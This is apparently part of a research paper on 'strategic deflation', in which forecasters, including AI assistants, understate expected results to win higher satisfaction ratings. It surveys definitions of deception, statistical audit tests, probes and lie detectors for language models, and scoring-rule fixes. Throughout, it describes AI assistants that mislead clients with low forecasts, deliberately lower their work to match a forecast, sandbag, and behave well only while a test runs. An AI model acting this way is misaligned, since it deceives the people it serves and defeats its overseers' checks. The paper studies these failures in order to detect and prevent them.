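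Philosophers disagree about whether silence can deceive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Feehan think that a person can deceive someone by letting them keep a false belief or by keeping them from learning a truth. Critics reply that leaving someone ignorant isn't the same as deceiving them. That objection hardly helps this builder, because his customer has a false belief about the likely date and got it from him.

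### Dwelling on the risks

Suppose the assistant tells the client that the materials could arrive late, that a key worker might fall ill and that the result could be worth only 40. These statements are all true and sincere, but the assistant never mentions 80, so the client wrongly concludes that 40 is almost certain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a 2025 paper on research into the inner workings of AI models, points out that deception can work by omission. A tool that only compared each sentence with what the model believed would therefore not detect the problem.

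Formal definitions of deception can give odd results when applied to forecasts. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines one agent as deceiving another about a claim if the first agent intentionally causes the second's decision, the second falsely believes the claim, and the first doesn't believe it. Suppose an assistant tells a client that the result will be 40, and the client believes it. If the result is 80, the client's belief was false and the assistant may have deceived them. If the result is 40, the belief was true, so the assistant didn't deceive them, even though it did the same thing in both cases.

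One solution is to look at a different claim, such as "80 is very unlikely", which is false either way. Another is to compare the client's belief with the assistant's belief instead of with the result. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception this way, so a listener can be deceived even if their belief turns out to be true. This suits forecasts better because whether somebody has deceived a client shouldn't depend on luck.

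### Making a low forecast come true

A low forecast can also come true because the forecaster tries less. In the earlier example, the assistant forecast 40 and then skipped the extra effort that would have raised the result to 60. The forecast was sincere, accurate and informative, so it violated no standard of good forecasting, but the client still lost 20 points.

To apply the counterfactual criterion here, we have to let the assistant's effort change with the score. If a score based on results alone made the extra effort worthwhile, the assistant would have delivered 60 and forecast 60, so its forecast of 40 meets the first condition. If it didn't, the assistant would have skipped the effort anyway, and the forecast of 40 wouldn't be strategic. The second condition holds only if "the evidence" includes what the assistant could have achieved, not just what it planned to do.

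Self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to learn from, even when nobody has a bad motive. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect that he would have an extremely poor quality of life if he woke up. They and his family decide to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but because Hans died, nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

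### A system that believes its own pessimism

In the hardest case, the forecaster sincerely believes its low forecast, but holds that belief because of how the score shaped its training. Suppose a developer tests two versions of an assistant that do equally good work. Version A correctly believes that the chance of 80 is 50%, while version B believes it is 25%. Both tell clients exactly what they believe, and the clients believe them. Version A scores 50 on average and version B scores 65, so the developer keeps version B.

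Version B is sincere but badly calibrated, since the results it gives a 25% chance happen half the time. It would still forecast 25% if we changed the score today, so version B's own motives are not strategic by the counterfactual criterion. But if the developer had chosen between the versions by their accuracy, they would have picked version A, and clients would be getting forecasts of 50%. When we apply the criterion to the training, it therefore shows that the score lowered the forecast.

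Version B believes its forecast, so accounts that require intent don't count the forecast as deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Sahbane and colleagues require only that the agent doesn't believe the claim. A model with no settled belief about its chances could therefore deceive under their definition but not under the stricter one.

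Other accounts define deception by a behaviour's function. Some predatory female fireflies copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. A firefly presumably doesn't know it is misleading them, but it flashes this way because flashes that fooled males brought food. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define deceptive states as ones whose function is to cause misinformation. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, extends this approach to people, counting behaviour as deceptive if its function is to mislead, whether or not the person intends to mislead anyone.

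Krstić doesn't count honest mistakes as deception. Someone who wrongly thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, misleads people without deceiving them. Defenders of the intent view could say that version B likewise passes on a mistake in good faith, and that any deception of the clients is by a developer who knows about the bias and keeps it.

However, version B's mistake persists because it misleads people, unlike the mistake about Sydney. The developer kept version B for its higher ratings, which it got because clients expected too little. This makes version B more like the firefly, or like the self-deceivers in Krstić's account, who are misled partly by their own misleading behaviour. The argument depends on why the pessimism survived. If pessimistic versions had scored better because they checked their work more carefully, the low expectations would be a by-product, and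 the function of the pessimism wouldn't be to mislead clients.

*AI Deception* avoids the question of intent but gives two different answers on whether version B is deceptive. Its formal definition requires the listener's belief to differ from the system's own. A client who trusts version B ends up sharing its belief, so version B doesn't deceive under that definition. But *AI Deception* also treats a false output as essentially deception if it has three observable marks of strategic behaviour: it becomes more likely when it benefits the sender, it keeps recurring in similar situations, and it demonstrably changes what listeners believe and do. Version B's forecasts have all three marks if we look at the whole of its training.

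Version B isn't lying, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is deceiving. For strategic deflation, the history of selection matters more than either label, because it affects what will fix the problem. Someone who is wrong about Sydney needs only a correction, but if the developer corrects version B's belief and keeps selecting for ratings, the pessimism is likely to return.

### What an outsider could check

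Some of these features are fairly easy to check. With enough forecasts and results, an outsider can measure accuracy and calibration, and estimate how cautious a forecaster is from how often results beat the forecast. They can also ask clients what they expect before the result arrives, to see whether the forecast has misled them. To check for omissions, they need access to what the forecaster knew, such as a doctor's test results or an AI agent's records.

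Sincerity is much harder to check. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems, leaves intent out of its definition of deception because auditors can't see it in a transcript. They compare what the system conveyed with a chosen set of facts and documents. They could catch an assistant that said "40" when its files showed that 80 was coming. If it said "at least 40", which would be true, they would have to judge whether leaving out the 80 mattered.

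Asking a model what it believes isn't enough to tell whether its forecast is honest. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has models rate how likely their answers are to be correct, but cautions that the ratings don't directly establish what a model believes. A model that has learned to give clients low forecasts might also give low ratings when auditors ask.

Actions may be better evidence of what an agent expects. Sahbane and colleagues define an agent as believing a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it seen that the claim was false. Suppose an assistant tells the client to expect 40 but books delivery space that would be needed only for 80. The booking suggests that its actual forecast is higher than the one it gave.

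The counterfactual criterion is easier to apply to AI systems than to people. A developer can tell a model that its score no longer depends on expectations and see whether its forecasts rise. This might expose deliberate deflation, but it wouldn't expose version B, which would still say 25%. To detect that, the developer would have to train copies of the model under different scoring rules and compare their forecasts for the same jobs. Nobody can rerun a surgeon's career under different incentives, so an outsider could only compare different surgeons, who will also differ in other ways.

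Even with AI systems, forecasts that stay the same under the new score aren't necessarily honest. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural test agrees with an agent's actual intentions if the agent responds optimally to every change in its situation. A model that didn't notice the new score, or didn't believe the developer, could keep lowering its forecasts out of habit.

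## Tests for strategic deflation and their limits

An auditor who can't see a forecaster's motives can still look for patterns in a long record of forecasts and results. Suppose an assistant has done many jobs like the 40-or-80 one, and the auditor has the forecast, its date and the result for each.

### Average error

The simplest test subtracts each forecast from its result and averages the differences. In the 40-or-80 job, the differences average zero after forecasts of 60 and +20 after forecasts of 40, a gap large enough to detect with a few dozen jobs. The average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, is 20 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal deflation.

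The auditor has to know what kind of figure the forecaster meant to give. Suppose a repair takes 10 days nine times out of ten and 60 days otherwise. The median is 10 days and the average is 15. A mechanic who honestly quotes the median will be 5 days too optimistic on average, while one who honestly quotes the average will finish early nine times out of ten.

Errors can also cancel out. An assistant that forecasts 10 points too low for clients who will rate it, and 10 points too high for equally many clients who won't, has an average error of zero. Averaging the two groups separately reveals both errors, but the auditor first has to guess that the forecasts depend on whether the client will rate the assistant.

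### Stated probabilities

If the assistant states probabilities, the auditor can check its calibration. If the assistant gives a 25% chance that a job will bring 80, and such jobs bring 80 half the time, the gap is 25 percentage points. These gaps are usually summarized by the *expected calibration error*, an average that weights each gap by how often the assistant stated that probability.

Honest forecasters also show some gaps by chance, so auditors have to tolerate small ones. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, study how a self-interested forecaster can best exploit this allowance when its audience trusts any forecaster who stays within it. In the job example, an allowance of 5 percentage points lets the assistant understate every chance by that amount, which adds 3 points to its average score.

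A calibration test can give an honest forecaster a reason to misreport. Suppose a doctor gives ten patients ten different risks of having a tumour. Each stated risk then applies to only one patient, who either has a tumour or doesn't, so every figure looks wrong. Giving all ten patients the same average risk would look much better. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes this incentive and reports that no earlier calibration measure avoided it completely.

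### How often results beat the forecast

Builders, airlines and companies usually state a single figure. Results beat it half the time if it is an honest median and 70% of the time if it is the 30th percentile.

To work out how many forecasts it takes to tell these apart, the auditor chooses two error rates. A one-sided 5% test wrongly flags an honest forecaster at most 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that the test flags the low forecaster 80% of the time. The number of forecasts needed is roughly

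n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² = 36.5,

so the auditor needs 37. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 mark the points on a bell curve with 5% and 20% of the area beyond them. In practice, the auditor flags a forecaster if at least 24 of the 37 results beat the forecast. An honest median forecaster gets there by luck 4.9% of the time, and one who states the 30th percentile gets there about 81% of the time.

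Milder deflation is much harder to detect. It takes about 153 forecasts to distinguish reports of the 40th percentile from reports of the median, but only 8 when the reports are of the 10th percentile.

These numbers hold only if the forecasts are independent. An auditor learns far less from 37 flights on one stormy day than from 37 flights spread over a year. If jobs come in batches of five that share a supplier, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.25, the auditor needs twice as many jobs.

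A single low forecast doesn't prove deflation, since the job may have looked bad. A result that beats the forecast adds little evidence, because that happens 50% of the time when the forecast is an honest median and 70% of the time when it is the 30th percentile. An auditor who put the chance of deflation at 10% should now raise it to 13%.

The test also doesn't measure how far results beat the forecast. In the 40-or-80 job, results beat the forecast half the time whether it is 40 or 60, so only the average error distinguishes the two forecasts.

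A related test looks for *bunching*, an unusual number of results just above the forecast. Suppose 100 of a company's quarterly results fall within a cent of an honest median forecast. About half should be above it, and 60 or more would exceed it by chance only 3% of the time. Bunching suggests that someone was trying to beat the forecast, but they may have adjusted the reported profit rather than the forecast. A careful forecaster can avoid bunching by varying how much it beats its forecasts.

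### Late revisions

An honest forecaster can't predict whether it will next raise or lower its forecast, because if it could, it would make that change now. Its revisions should therefore average zero, and they shouldn't predict whether the result will beat the latest forecast.

Suppose the assistant forecasts 80 to win the job, lowers the forecast to 40 the day before delivery, and delivers 60 on average. An auditor who pools both forecasts finds an average error of zero. If the forecasts are dated, the auditor can see that the forecast dropped and that results then beat it, as often happened with company earnings.

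A forecaster who overreacts to bad news produces the same pattern without acting strategically. An assistant that forecasts low from the start has no need to lower its forecasts later.

### A second forecaster

The auditor can also give the same information to an independent forecaster who gains nothing from low expectations. If a job looks bad, both forecasts should be low. The auditor can compare the forecasts before the result is known, so this test can help with a one-off event such as an operation, although a single gap between two forecasts is weak evidence of deflation.

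The assistant may have given a lower forecast because it knew something that wasn't in the files. Comparing forecasts with results over many jobs can show whether that knowledge justified the lower figure. If the assistant forecasts 45, the second forecaster forecasts 60 and the results average 60, it didn't. The second forecaster should have a different background, because two AI models trained on similar ratings might both be too pessimistic.

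### Changing the score or the audience

In a more direct test, the auditor tells the assistant that the client's expectation affects its score for a randomly chosen half of the jobs, and that it doesn't for the other half. In the earlier example with a small penalty for inaccuracy, the forecast was 45 when the expectation affected the score and 60 when it didn't. If forecasts vary between jobs with a standard deviation of 20 points, 22 jobs in each group are enough to detect this 15-point difference with the same error rates as before. With an AI system, the auditor can run the same job under both conditions, which usually takes fewer jobs.

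This experiment applies the counterfactual criterion, so, like the criterion, it misses a system whose training made it sincerely pessimistic. A system that recognizes the test can also behave well until the experiment ends.

If nobody can change the score, the auditor may be able to compare what the forecaster tells different people. A builder who tells the customer that the work will finish on 20 June might still book the decorators for 2 June. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?*, used this approach on stock analysts. They looked for cases where an analyst publicly recommended a share while fund managers connected to that analyst were selling it. Managers were more likely to vote for such analysts in industry competitions, apparently as thanks for private information. Among the recommended shares, those these managers bought did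 better than those they sold.

The analysts were too optimistic in public, but comparing what a forecaster tells different audiences can also reveal forecasts that are too low. The auditor has to compare forecasts of the same kind, since a builder can honestly give a customer a safe completion date and a decorator the most likely one. The comparison can't detect a forecaster who gives everyone the same low figure.

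### When caution looks like deflation

Most of these tests can show that a forecast is low but not why. A forecaster who hates breaking promises will also give low forecasts, even if nobody rewards lowering expectations.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, estimate how strongly a forecaster feels about this. Let e be the result minus the forecast. They assume that the forecaster tries to minimize the average of

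α × |e|^p when the result beats the forecast, and

(1 − α) × |e|^p when it falls short.

If α (alpha) is 0.5, both kinds of error are equally bad. If α is below 0.5, overpromising is worse. The power p is 1 if the harm grows in proportion to the error and 2 if it grows with the square of the error.

When p = 1, the best forecast is the percentile that matches α. A forecaster with α = 0.3 weights overpromising 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as heavily as underpromising, so it states the 30th percentile. The 37-forecast test would flag this forecaster about 81% of the time, although its forecasts are only cautious.

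The auditor can also work backwards from the record. With p = 1, the share of results that fall short of the forecast estimates α. If 26 of 37 results beat the forecast, the estimate is 11/37, or 0.30. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.44, so the forecaster may mind overpromising anywhere from 1.3 to 5.7 times as much as underpromising. With p = 2, the estimate is

α = ½ × (1 − average error / average size of the error).

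The next step is to test whether a single value of α explains the whole record. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (2023) describes this as a joint test of α and of whether the forecaster used its information well. If α is 0.3, results should beat the forecast 70% of the time, whether the earlier news was good or bad and whether the job was easy or hard. If the rate depends on something the forecaster already knew, no single α fits.

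Elliott and colleagues applied the method to 108 professional forecasters of US economic growth, each with at least 20 quarterly forecasts. Of these, 90 forecast too little growth on average. When the researchers assumed that overpredicting and underpredicting were equally bad, they rejected rationality for nearly 30% of the forecasters. When they let α vary, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, which is what chance would produce. A modest dislike of overpredicting was enough to explain the low forecasts. But with so few forecasts per person, the test would probably miss many real mistakes.

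An estimate of α describes how someone forecasts but not their motive. For example, the assistant that forecasts 45 does so because its score rewards low expectations and lightly penalizes inaccuracy. With p = 2, its record gives an α of 0.125. An honest forecaster who minds overpromising seven times as much as underpromising has the same α and also forecasts 45, so if every job has even odds, their records look the same.

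Jobs with different odds can separate them:

| Chance of 80 | Honest but cautious forecaster | Assistant scored on disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 |
| 90% | 62.5 | 65 |
| 100% | 80 | 70 |

A cautious forecaster has no reason to aim low when it already knows the result, but the score still rewards a low forecast. Auditors should therefore examine jobs where the result was known before the forecast. An assistant that has finished an 80-point job and tells the client to expect 70 can't justify that forecast as caution. But an assistant that knows about the test can be honest about certain results and lower only its other forecasts.

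Elliott and colleagues' formula also can't distinguish between motives that affect some clients more than others. Suppose a builder's results beat the forecast 90% of the time for clients who leave ratings and 50% of the time for everyone else. Deflation could explain the gap, but so could an honest builder giving more cautious forecasts to the clients who would suffer most from a delay, if those clients are also more likely to leave ratings.

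### Passing a calibration test while withholding information

Suppose half of the assistant's jobs have a 30% chance of success and the other half have a 90% chance. Feng and Tang use these numbers to show that a forecaster who says "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says "30%" or "90%" depending on the job.

Now suppose that success is worth 80 points and failure 40, and that only clients whose jobs have a 90% chance of success leave ratings. If the assistant tells every client that the chance is 60%, the clients who leave ratings expect too little, and its average score from them rises from 72.4 to 85.6. The other clients expect too much, but this doesn't affect its score because they don't rate it. The assistant still passes the calibration test, but testing each group of clients separately would reveal the deflation.

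*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) proves that a forecaster can merge honest forecasts and remain calibrated, as long as the average stays right. In the paper's example, each day's weather matches the previous day's 80% of the time. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Another forecaster says 60% or 40%, by sometimes giving the same forecast after both kinds of day. Both are calibrated in the long run. A calibration test therefore limits the assistant in the same way as a client who knows its habits. The assistant can choose whose expectations to lower, but it can't lower them on average.

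A forecaster can even pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the weather. If an opponent controls the weather and makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keeps it dry otherwise, any fixed method of forecasting will fail. But the opponent can't plan around a forecaster who chooses at random between nearby figures. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes in the right way becomes calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) lists several broader families of tests that an ignorant forecaster can also pass by randomizing.

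In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) therefore recommend judging expertise by the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The score is the sum of a calibration part and a *refinement* part. The calibration part measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, and the refinement part depends on resolution, or how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. In their example, it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one scores 0, the best possible score. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, all of it from poor refinement.

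In the job example, always saying 60% gives a Brier score of 0.24, while saying 30% or 90% gives 0.15. But the worse score doesn't show whether the assistant was hiding the odds or didn't know them. The auditor's choice of scoring rule can also affect which forecaster ranks higher. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, give an example in which two perfectly calibrated forecasters swap ranks under a different rule, even though both rules give the best average score to someone who states the true odds.

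A second forecaster can also help. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a cross-calibration test, which checks how often an event occurred after each combination of forecasts. If the assistant always says 60% and an informed rival says 30% or 90%, the auditor looks at the jobs where the rival said 90%. Nine in ten of these succeed, so the assistant's 60% was too low. A forecaster who states the true odds always passes in the long run, whatever the rival says.

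### Results lowered to match the forecast

Suppose the assistant could deliver 60 with extra effort, but forecasts and delivers 40. Its average error is zero, its results never beat its forecasts, and it has nothing to revise. An independent forecaster of the assistant's results would also predict 40.

The auditor therefore has to compare results as well as forecasts. If the assistant delivers 60 when expectations don't affect its score and 40 when they do, this scoring has lowered the quality of its work. The auditor could also ask an independent expert what a competent worker could have achieved, or have one assistant make the forecast and another do the work without seeing the forecast, so that neither can match the result to the forecast.

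### Which tests to combine

Each way of avoiding detection calls for a different combination of tests.

| What the forecaster does | Tests that can expose it |
|---|---|
| Lowers all its forecasts | average error, or calibration if it states probabilities |
| Lowers forecasts only for clients who rate it | the same tests for each group of clients, plus a comparison of audiences |
| Promises a lot, then cuts the forecast before delivery | dated revisions and the error of the last forecast |
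| Gives the same vague probability for every job | Brier score and cross-calibration with an informed rival |
| Claims that it was only being cautious | a changed score, and jobs where it already knew the result |
| Lowers results to match its forecasts | results under a changed score, and an expert's view of what was possible |
| Sincerely believes forecasts that are too low | calibration, plus copies trained under different scores |

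An auditor who runs seven independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, will flag about 30% of honest forecasters at least once. To keep the overall rate at about 5%, each test needs a false-positive rate of about 0.7%, which requires more data. No combination of tests will work for a surgeon who operates on a patient once and whose other cases are all different.

### Reading a model's internal beliefs

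An auditor may be able to look inside an AI system. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to read information from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026) find in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, which gives auditors some reason to look for those beliefs.

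In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a language model built for forecasting. Answers the model gave with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time. The probe's estimates had an expected calibration error of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the model's stated confidence. The researchers also removed news articles from the model's instructions one at a time. In 107 of the 460 cases where this clearly changed the forecast, the model's written reasoning didn't change. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those cases.

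An auditor could use such a probe to check an assistant's forecasts. If the assistant tells clients that the chance of 80 is 25% while the probe's estimate is 50%, the auditor has reason to investigate. But Sarfati and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether answers would be right, so it may pick up information that the model has but doesn't use. A gap between the two estimates therefore doesn't prove that the model is hiding what it believes.

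Sometimes an auditor can use the scores a model gives to possible answers instead of a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model judging whether conclusions followed from their premises said yes every time, but the scores it gave to "yes" and "no" before answering separated valid conclusions from invalid ones quite well. An auditor could similarly use an assistant's scores to check how close it came to giving a higher forecast.

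Lie detectors are a more direct approach, but they work poorly on lies that a model has learned in training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50%. On models instructed to lie, the three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities scored 81% to 85%. The researchers then trained models to behave in a hidden way and deny it. One gave some users overly positive feedback, and another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. The same three detectors scored 50% to 65% on the trained models.

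The fourth detector, an AI model that read the other models' written reasoning, scored 82%. But the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which made detection easier. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They also found a mistake in a well-known 2025 study of probes, which had reported that its probes caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. After the correction, the probes caught 73%.

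Some forms of deflation would escape even a good lie detector. *Telling FIBS* (2026) targets statements that a model believes to be false, not true but misleading ones such as "at least 40". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that a probe for truth may instead be tracking how likely or coherent a statement sounds. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) found that probes could miss a hostile model that had learned to justify its behaviour to itself, because its activations showed no sign of conflict. An assistant that sincerely believes its low forecasts would presumably show no conflict either, so an auditor would have to compare its past forecasts with the results.

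## Objectives that remove or weaken the incentive

Tests can catch some strategic deflation, but a designer may be able to prevent it by changing the objective. Some changes work by removing disappointment from the score. Others keep it but require someone to choose a reference point or the size of a payment, and a poor choice creates new incentives.

### Scoring results alone

The simplest change is to leave the expectation out of the score. The assistant then gets 60 points on average for the 40-or-80 job, whatever it tells the client.

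This score also ignores disappointment that doesn't depend on forecasts. Suppose the assistant can do either the 40-or-80 job or a safe one worth 55. With η = 1 and λ = 2, a client who knows the odds values the risky job at 50 and so prefers the safe one. An assistant scored on results chooses the risky job because it averages 60.

An assistant that gains nothing from a low forecast doesn't gain from an honest one either. It may forecast 40 out of habit or give no forecast, and it has no reason to warn the client when it learns that the result will be 40.

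The designer also needs a measure of the result that, unlike a satisfaction rating, doesn't depend on what the client expected. For tires, tread life in miles would work. Some results, such as a haircut or a wedding speech, can only be judged by opinion, so the designer could ask for ratings from people who never heard the forecast.

### Fixing the reference point in advance

A designer who wants to keep disappointment in the objective can fix the reference point before the assistant speaks, for example by asking the client what they expect. The assistant then has no reason to lower that expectation, but it also has no reason to correct it if it is too high.

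With repeat clients, the assistant can also use one job to lower a client's expectations before the designer records them for the next job. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with judging an AI system by a person's initial preferences. Asking the person again later may not help, because the system may already have influenced the new answer.

Another option is a target that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (Vaidanis, Stavrou and Kountouris, 2026) studies how a network should divide resources such as power or bandwidth among its users. Each user has a target level of service. Improvements are very valuable below the target and add less and less above it. Because the target is part of the design, the network can't raise its score by telling users to expect slow downloads.

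Vaidanis and colleagues caution that the network may leave one user below target if the others gain enough, unless the designer adds a separate rule against it. They also show that penalizing shortfalls brings the total shortfall close to the minimum, and that doubling the penalty halves the upper limit on the remaining gap.

Somebody still has to choose the target, and a low target weakens the incentive to do good work, just as a low expectation does. A firm that can't lower its customers' expectations may instead lobby whoever sets the target for a lower one. The target may also have little to do with disappointment, since a client who expected 80 will be unhappy with 60 even if the official target was 50.

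### The reference point in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the training method that *KTO* introduced, deals with its reference point differently. It trains a language model on outputs labelled desirable or undesirable. For each output, let g be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write it now than before training. The reference point, z₀, is the average of g over the outputs that the model might write. The values are

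λ_D × σ(β(g − z₀)) for a desirable output, and

λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − g)) for an undesirable one.

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, β controls how quickly it rises, and each λ weights one of the two kinds of output. The model is trained to maximize the average value.

If β and λ_D are both 1, a desirable output with g = 2 has a value of 0.73 when z₀ is 1. Lowering z₀ to 0 would raise that value to 0.88 without making the model more likely to write the output, much as lowering a person's expectations can raise their satisfaction score.

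KTO gives the model no credit for lowering the reference point, z₀. Training adjusts a model by following the gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would affect the value, and KTO treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The stated purpose is to make training more stable. The reference point still moves during training, because KTO estimates it again from each batch of examples.

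But a user's expectation affects the label, not z₀. If users give more thumbs-ups after hearing low forecasts, the method will make low forecasts more likely, even with z₀ held constant. The simulated-user experiments described earlier used this method, and the models still learned to mislead users. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the flawed feedback, not the training method, and saw similar results in preliminary experiments with another method.

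The source of the labels therefore matters more than the blocked gradient. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of reference point to train models that write code. If the labels come from running the code, a low forecast can't improve them, because whether a program crashes doesn't depend on what the user expected.

### Using a built-in expectation

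A designer can also use a built-in expectation that the assistant can't change by talking, such as the true odds in Kőszegi and Rabin's formula. The designer has to get these odds from someone other than the assistant, because the assistant could otherwise understate the chance of a good result.

Even with the right odds, a free chance of something better can lower this score if loss aversion is strong. The assistant can then raise the score by removing hope. Suppose η = 1 and λ = 3, and a client has a 25% chance of winning a grant worth 100 points.

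- If the client wins, they get 100 points plus a gain of 75, because they had a 75% chance of getting nothing. The total is 175.
- If the client loses, they get 0 points minus a loss of 75, because they had a 25% chance of 100 and losses count three times as much. The total is −75.

The average score is 0.25 × 175 − 0.75 × 75 = −12.5. A client who is certain to get nothing scores 0, so the assistant scores higher if it misses the application deadline.

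In general, a chance p of a prize G, with nothing otherwise, is worth

pG × [1 − η(λ − 1)(1 − p)].

With these weights, the value is negative whenever the chance is below 50%. With λ = 2 it is never negative.

A client whose feelings match the score exactly would still choose to apply, even if they really would be happier without the hope. If they expected nothing, the sudden chance of a grant would be worth 50 points to them. If they were already counting on the 25% chance, losing it would leave them at −75, which is worse than −12.5. So the assistant would be making a choice the client would reject in either case.

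The designer can avoid this by keeping η(λ − 1) at 1 or below, although the score will then understate the disappointment of people who feel losses more strongly. Gul's model never has this problem. With β = 2, the chance of the grant is worth 10 points.

### Adding a penalty for inaccurate forecasts

In the earlier example with a small penalty for inaccuracy, the assistant forecast 45 instead of 60. The size of this bias depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the designer subtracts κ(r − x)² from the original score, where r is the forecast, x is the result and κ (kappa) is the weight on accuracy, and suppose the client believes the forecast. We can find the forecast that scores best by working out how the score changes when the assistant raises the forecast slightly.

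1. The gain-loss part of the score falls by η per point if the result beats the forecast and by ηλ per point if it falls short. The average fall is s = η[P(x above r) + λ·P(x below r)], where P means probability.
2. The average squared error is (r − E[x])² plus the variance of the results, where E[x] is the average result. The forecast doesn't affect the variance. If the forecast is below the average, raising it therefore reduces the penalty by 2κ(E[x] − r) per point.
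3. At the best forecast, the two effects are equal, so 2κ(E[x] − r) = s. This gives r = E[x] − s/(2κ).

In the job example, η = 1 and λ = 2, so s is ½ + 2 × ½ = 1.5 for any forecast between 40 and 80. With the earlier penalty of κ = 0.05, the forecast is 60 − 1.5/0.1 = 45.

| Weight on accuracy (κ) | Best forecast | Average penalty for honestly forecasting 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.03 | 40 | 12 |
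| 0.05 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 55 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 59 | 300 |

The bias shrinks as κ rises but never disappears. The penalty also makes the assistant avoid unpredictable work. With κ = 0.05, the assistant would choose a certain result of 37 over the 40-or-80 job, even though that job never yields less than 40. The job scores 41.25 with the best forecast, while the certain result scores 42 if the assistant forecasts 27.

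### Proper scoring rules

The squared penalty works much better when the forecaster has no other stake in what the client believes, because s is then zero and the best forecast is exactly the average, 60. The penalty is then a *proper scoring rule*, a payment under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected result. The Brier score does the same for probabilities.

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) studies forecasters who have a stake in how their forecasts are used. In its example, a city asks experts about the risk of extreme weather before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. One expert has ties to a construction company, and another owns property that would lose value if the city built the barriers.

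They prove that if the right decision depends on the experts' beliefs, no finite budget for accuracy payments can guarantee that decision. In the worst case, the distortion is at least proportional to the experts' stakes divided by the budget. The bias in the job example, s/(2κ), follows the same pattern.

The penalty needed to limit understatement can be much larger than the value of the job. Suppose the assistant reports the probability of an outcome of 80 instead of a single figure. Each percentage point of understatement adds 0.6 points to its original score. To limit the understatement to one percentage point, the designer would have to subtract 3,000 times the Brier score. An honest assistant would then lose an average of 750 points on a job worth 60.

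Wüthrich and colleagues show that adding forecasters helps because each one has less influence. Suppose ten assistants each have the original score with κ = 0.05, and the client expects the average of their forecasts. Each assistant forecasts only 1.5 points too low, instead of 15. But if the assistants are copies of one model trained to maximize their combined score, the bias returns to 15 points. With a fixed budget, adding forecasters also gives each one less reason to work hard on its forecast.

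A much smaller penalty is enough if the score has no gain-loss part. When the score is the result minus κ(r − x)², the assistant forecasts 60 for any κ above zero. With κ = 0.001, the penalty lowers an honest assistant's score by only 0.4 points on average and hardly affects which jobs it takes. This gives an assistant scored on results a reason to forecast honestly, though the score still ignores disappointment.

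If the forecaster also does the work, the designer shouldn't reward accuracy alone. An assistant could make its forecasts perfect by ensuring that the 40-or-80 job always comes out at 40. Wüthrich and colleagues mention a similar danger at a software company, where an employee who has predicted a late release may sabotage the work to make the prediction come true.

### Weitzman's bonus scheme

Soviet planners faced a version of the deflation problem. Factory managers earned bonuses for beating production targets, so they tried to convince planners that output would be low. In 1971 the government began introducing a scheme that also rewarded managers for choosing higher targets. In *The new Soviet incentive model*, Weitzman (1976) worked out how the scheme affects the target a manager chooses.

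The planners first propose a target and a bonus. The manager may then choose a different target, which raises or lowers the bonus by b for each unit added to or removed from the proposed target. After production, the manager earns a for each unit above the chosen target or loses c for each unit below it. The rates must satisfy a < b < c, so that managers earn more for a promised unit than for an unpromised one, and lose more for a missing unit than they gained by promising it.

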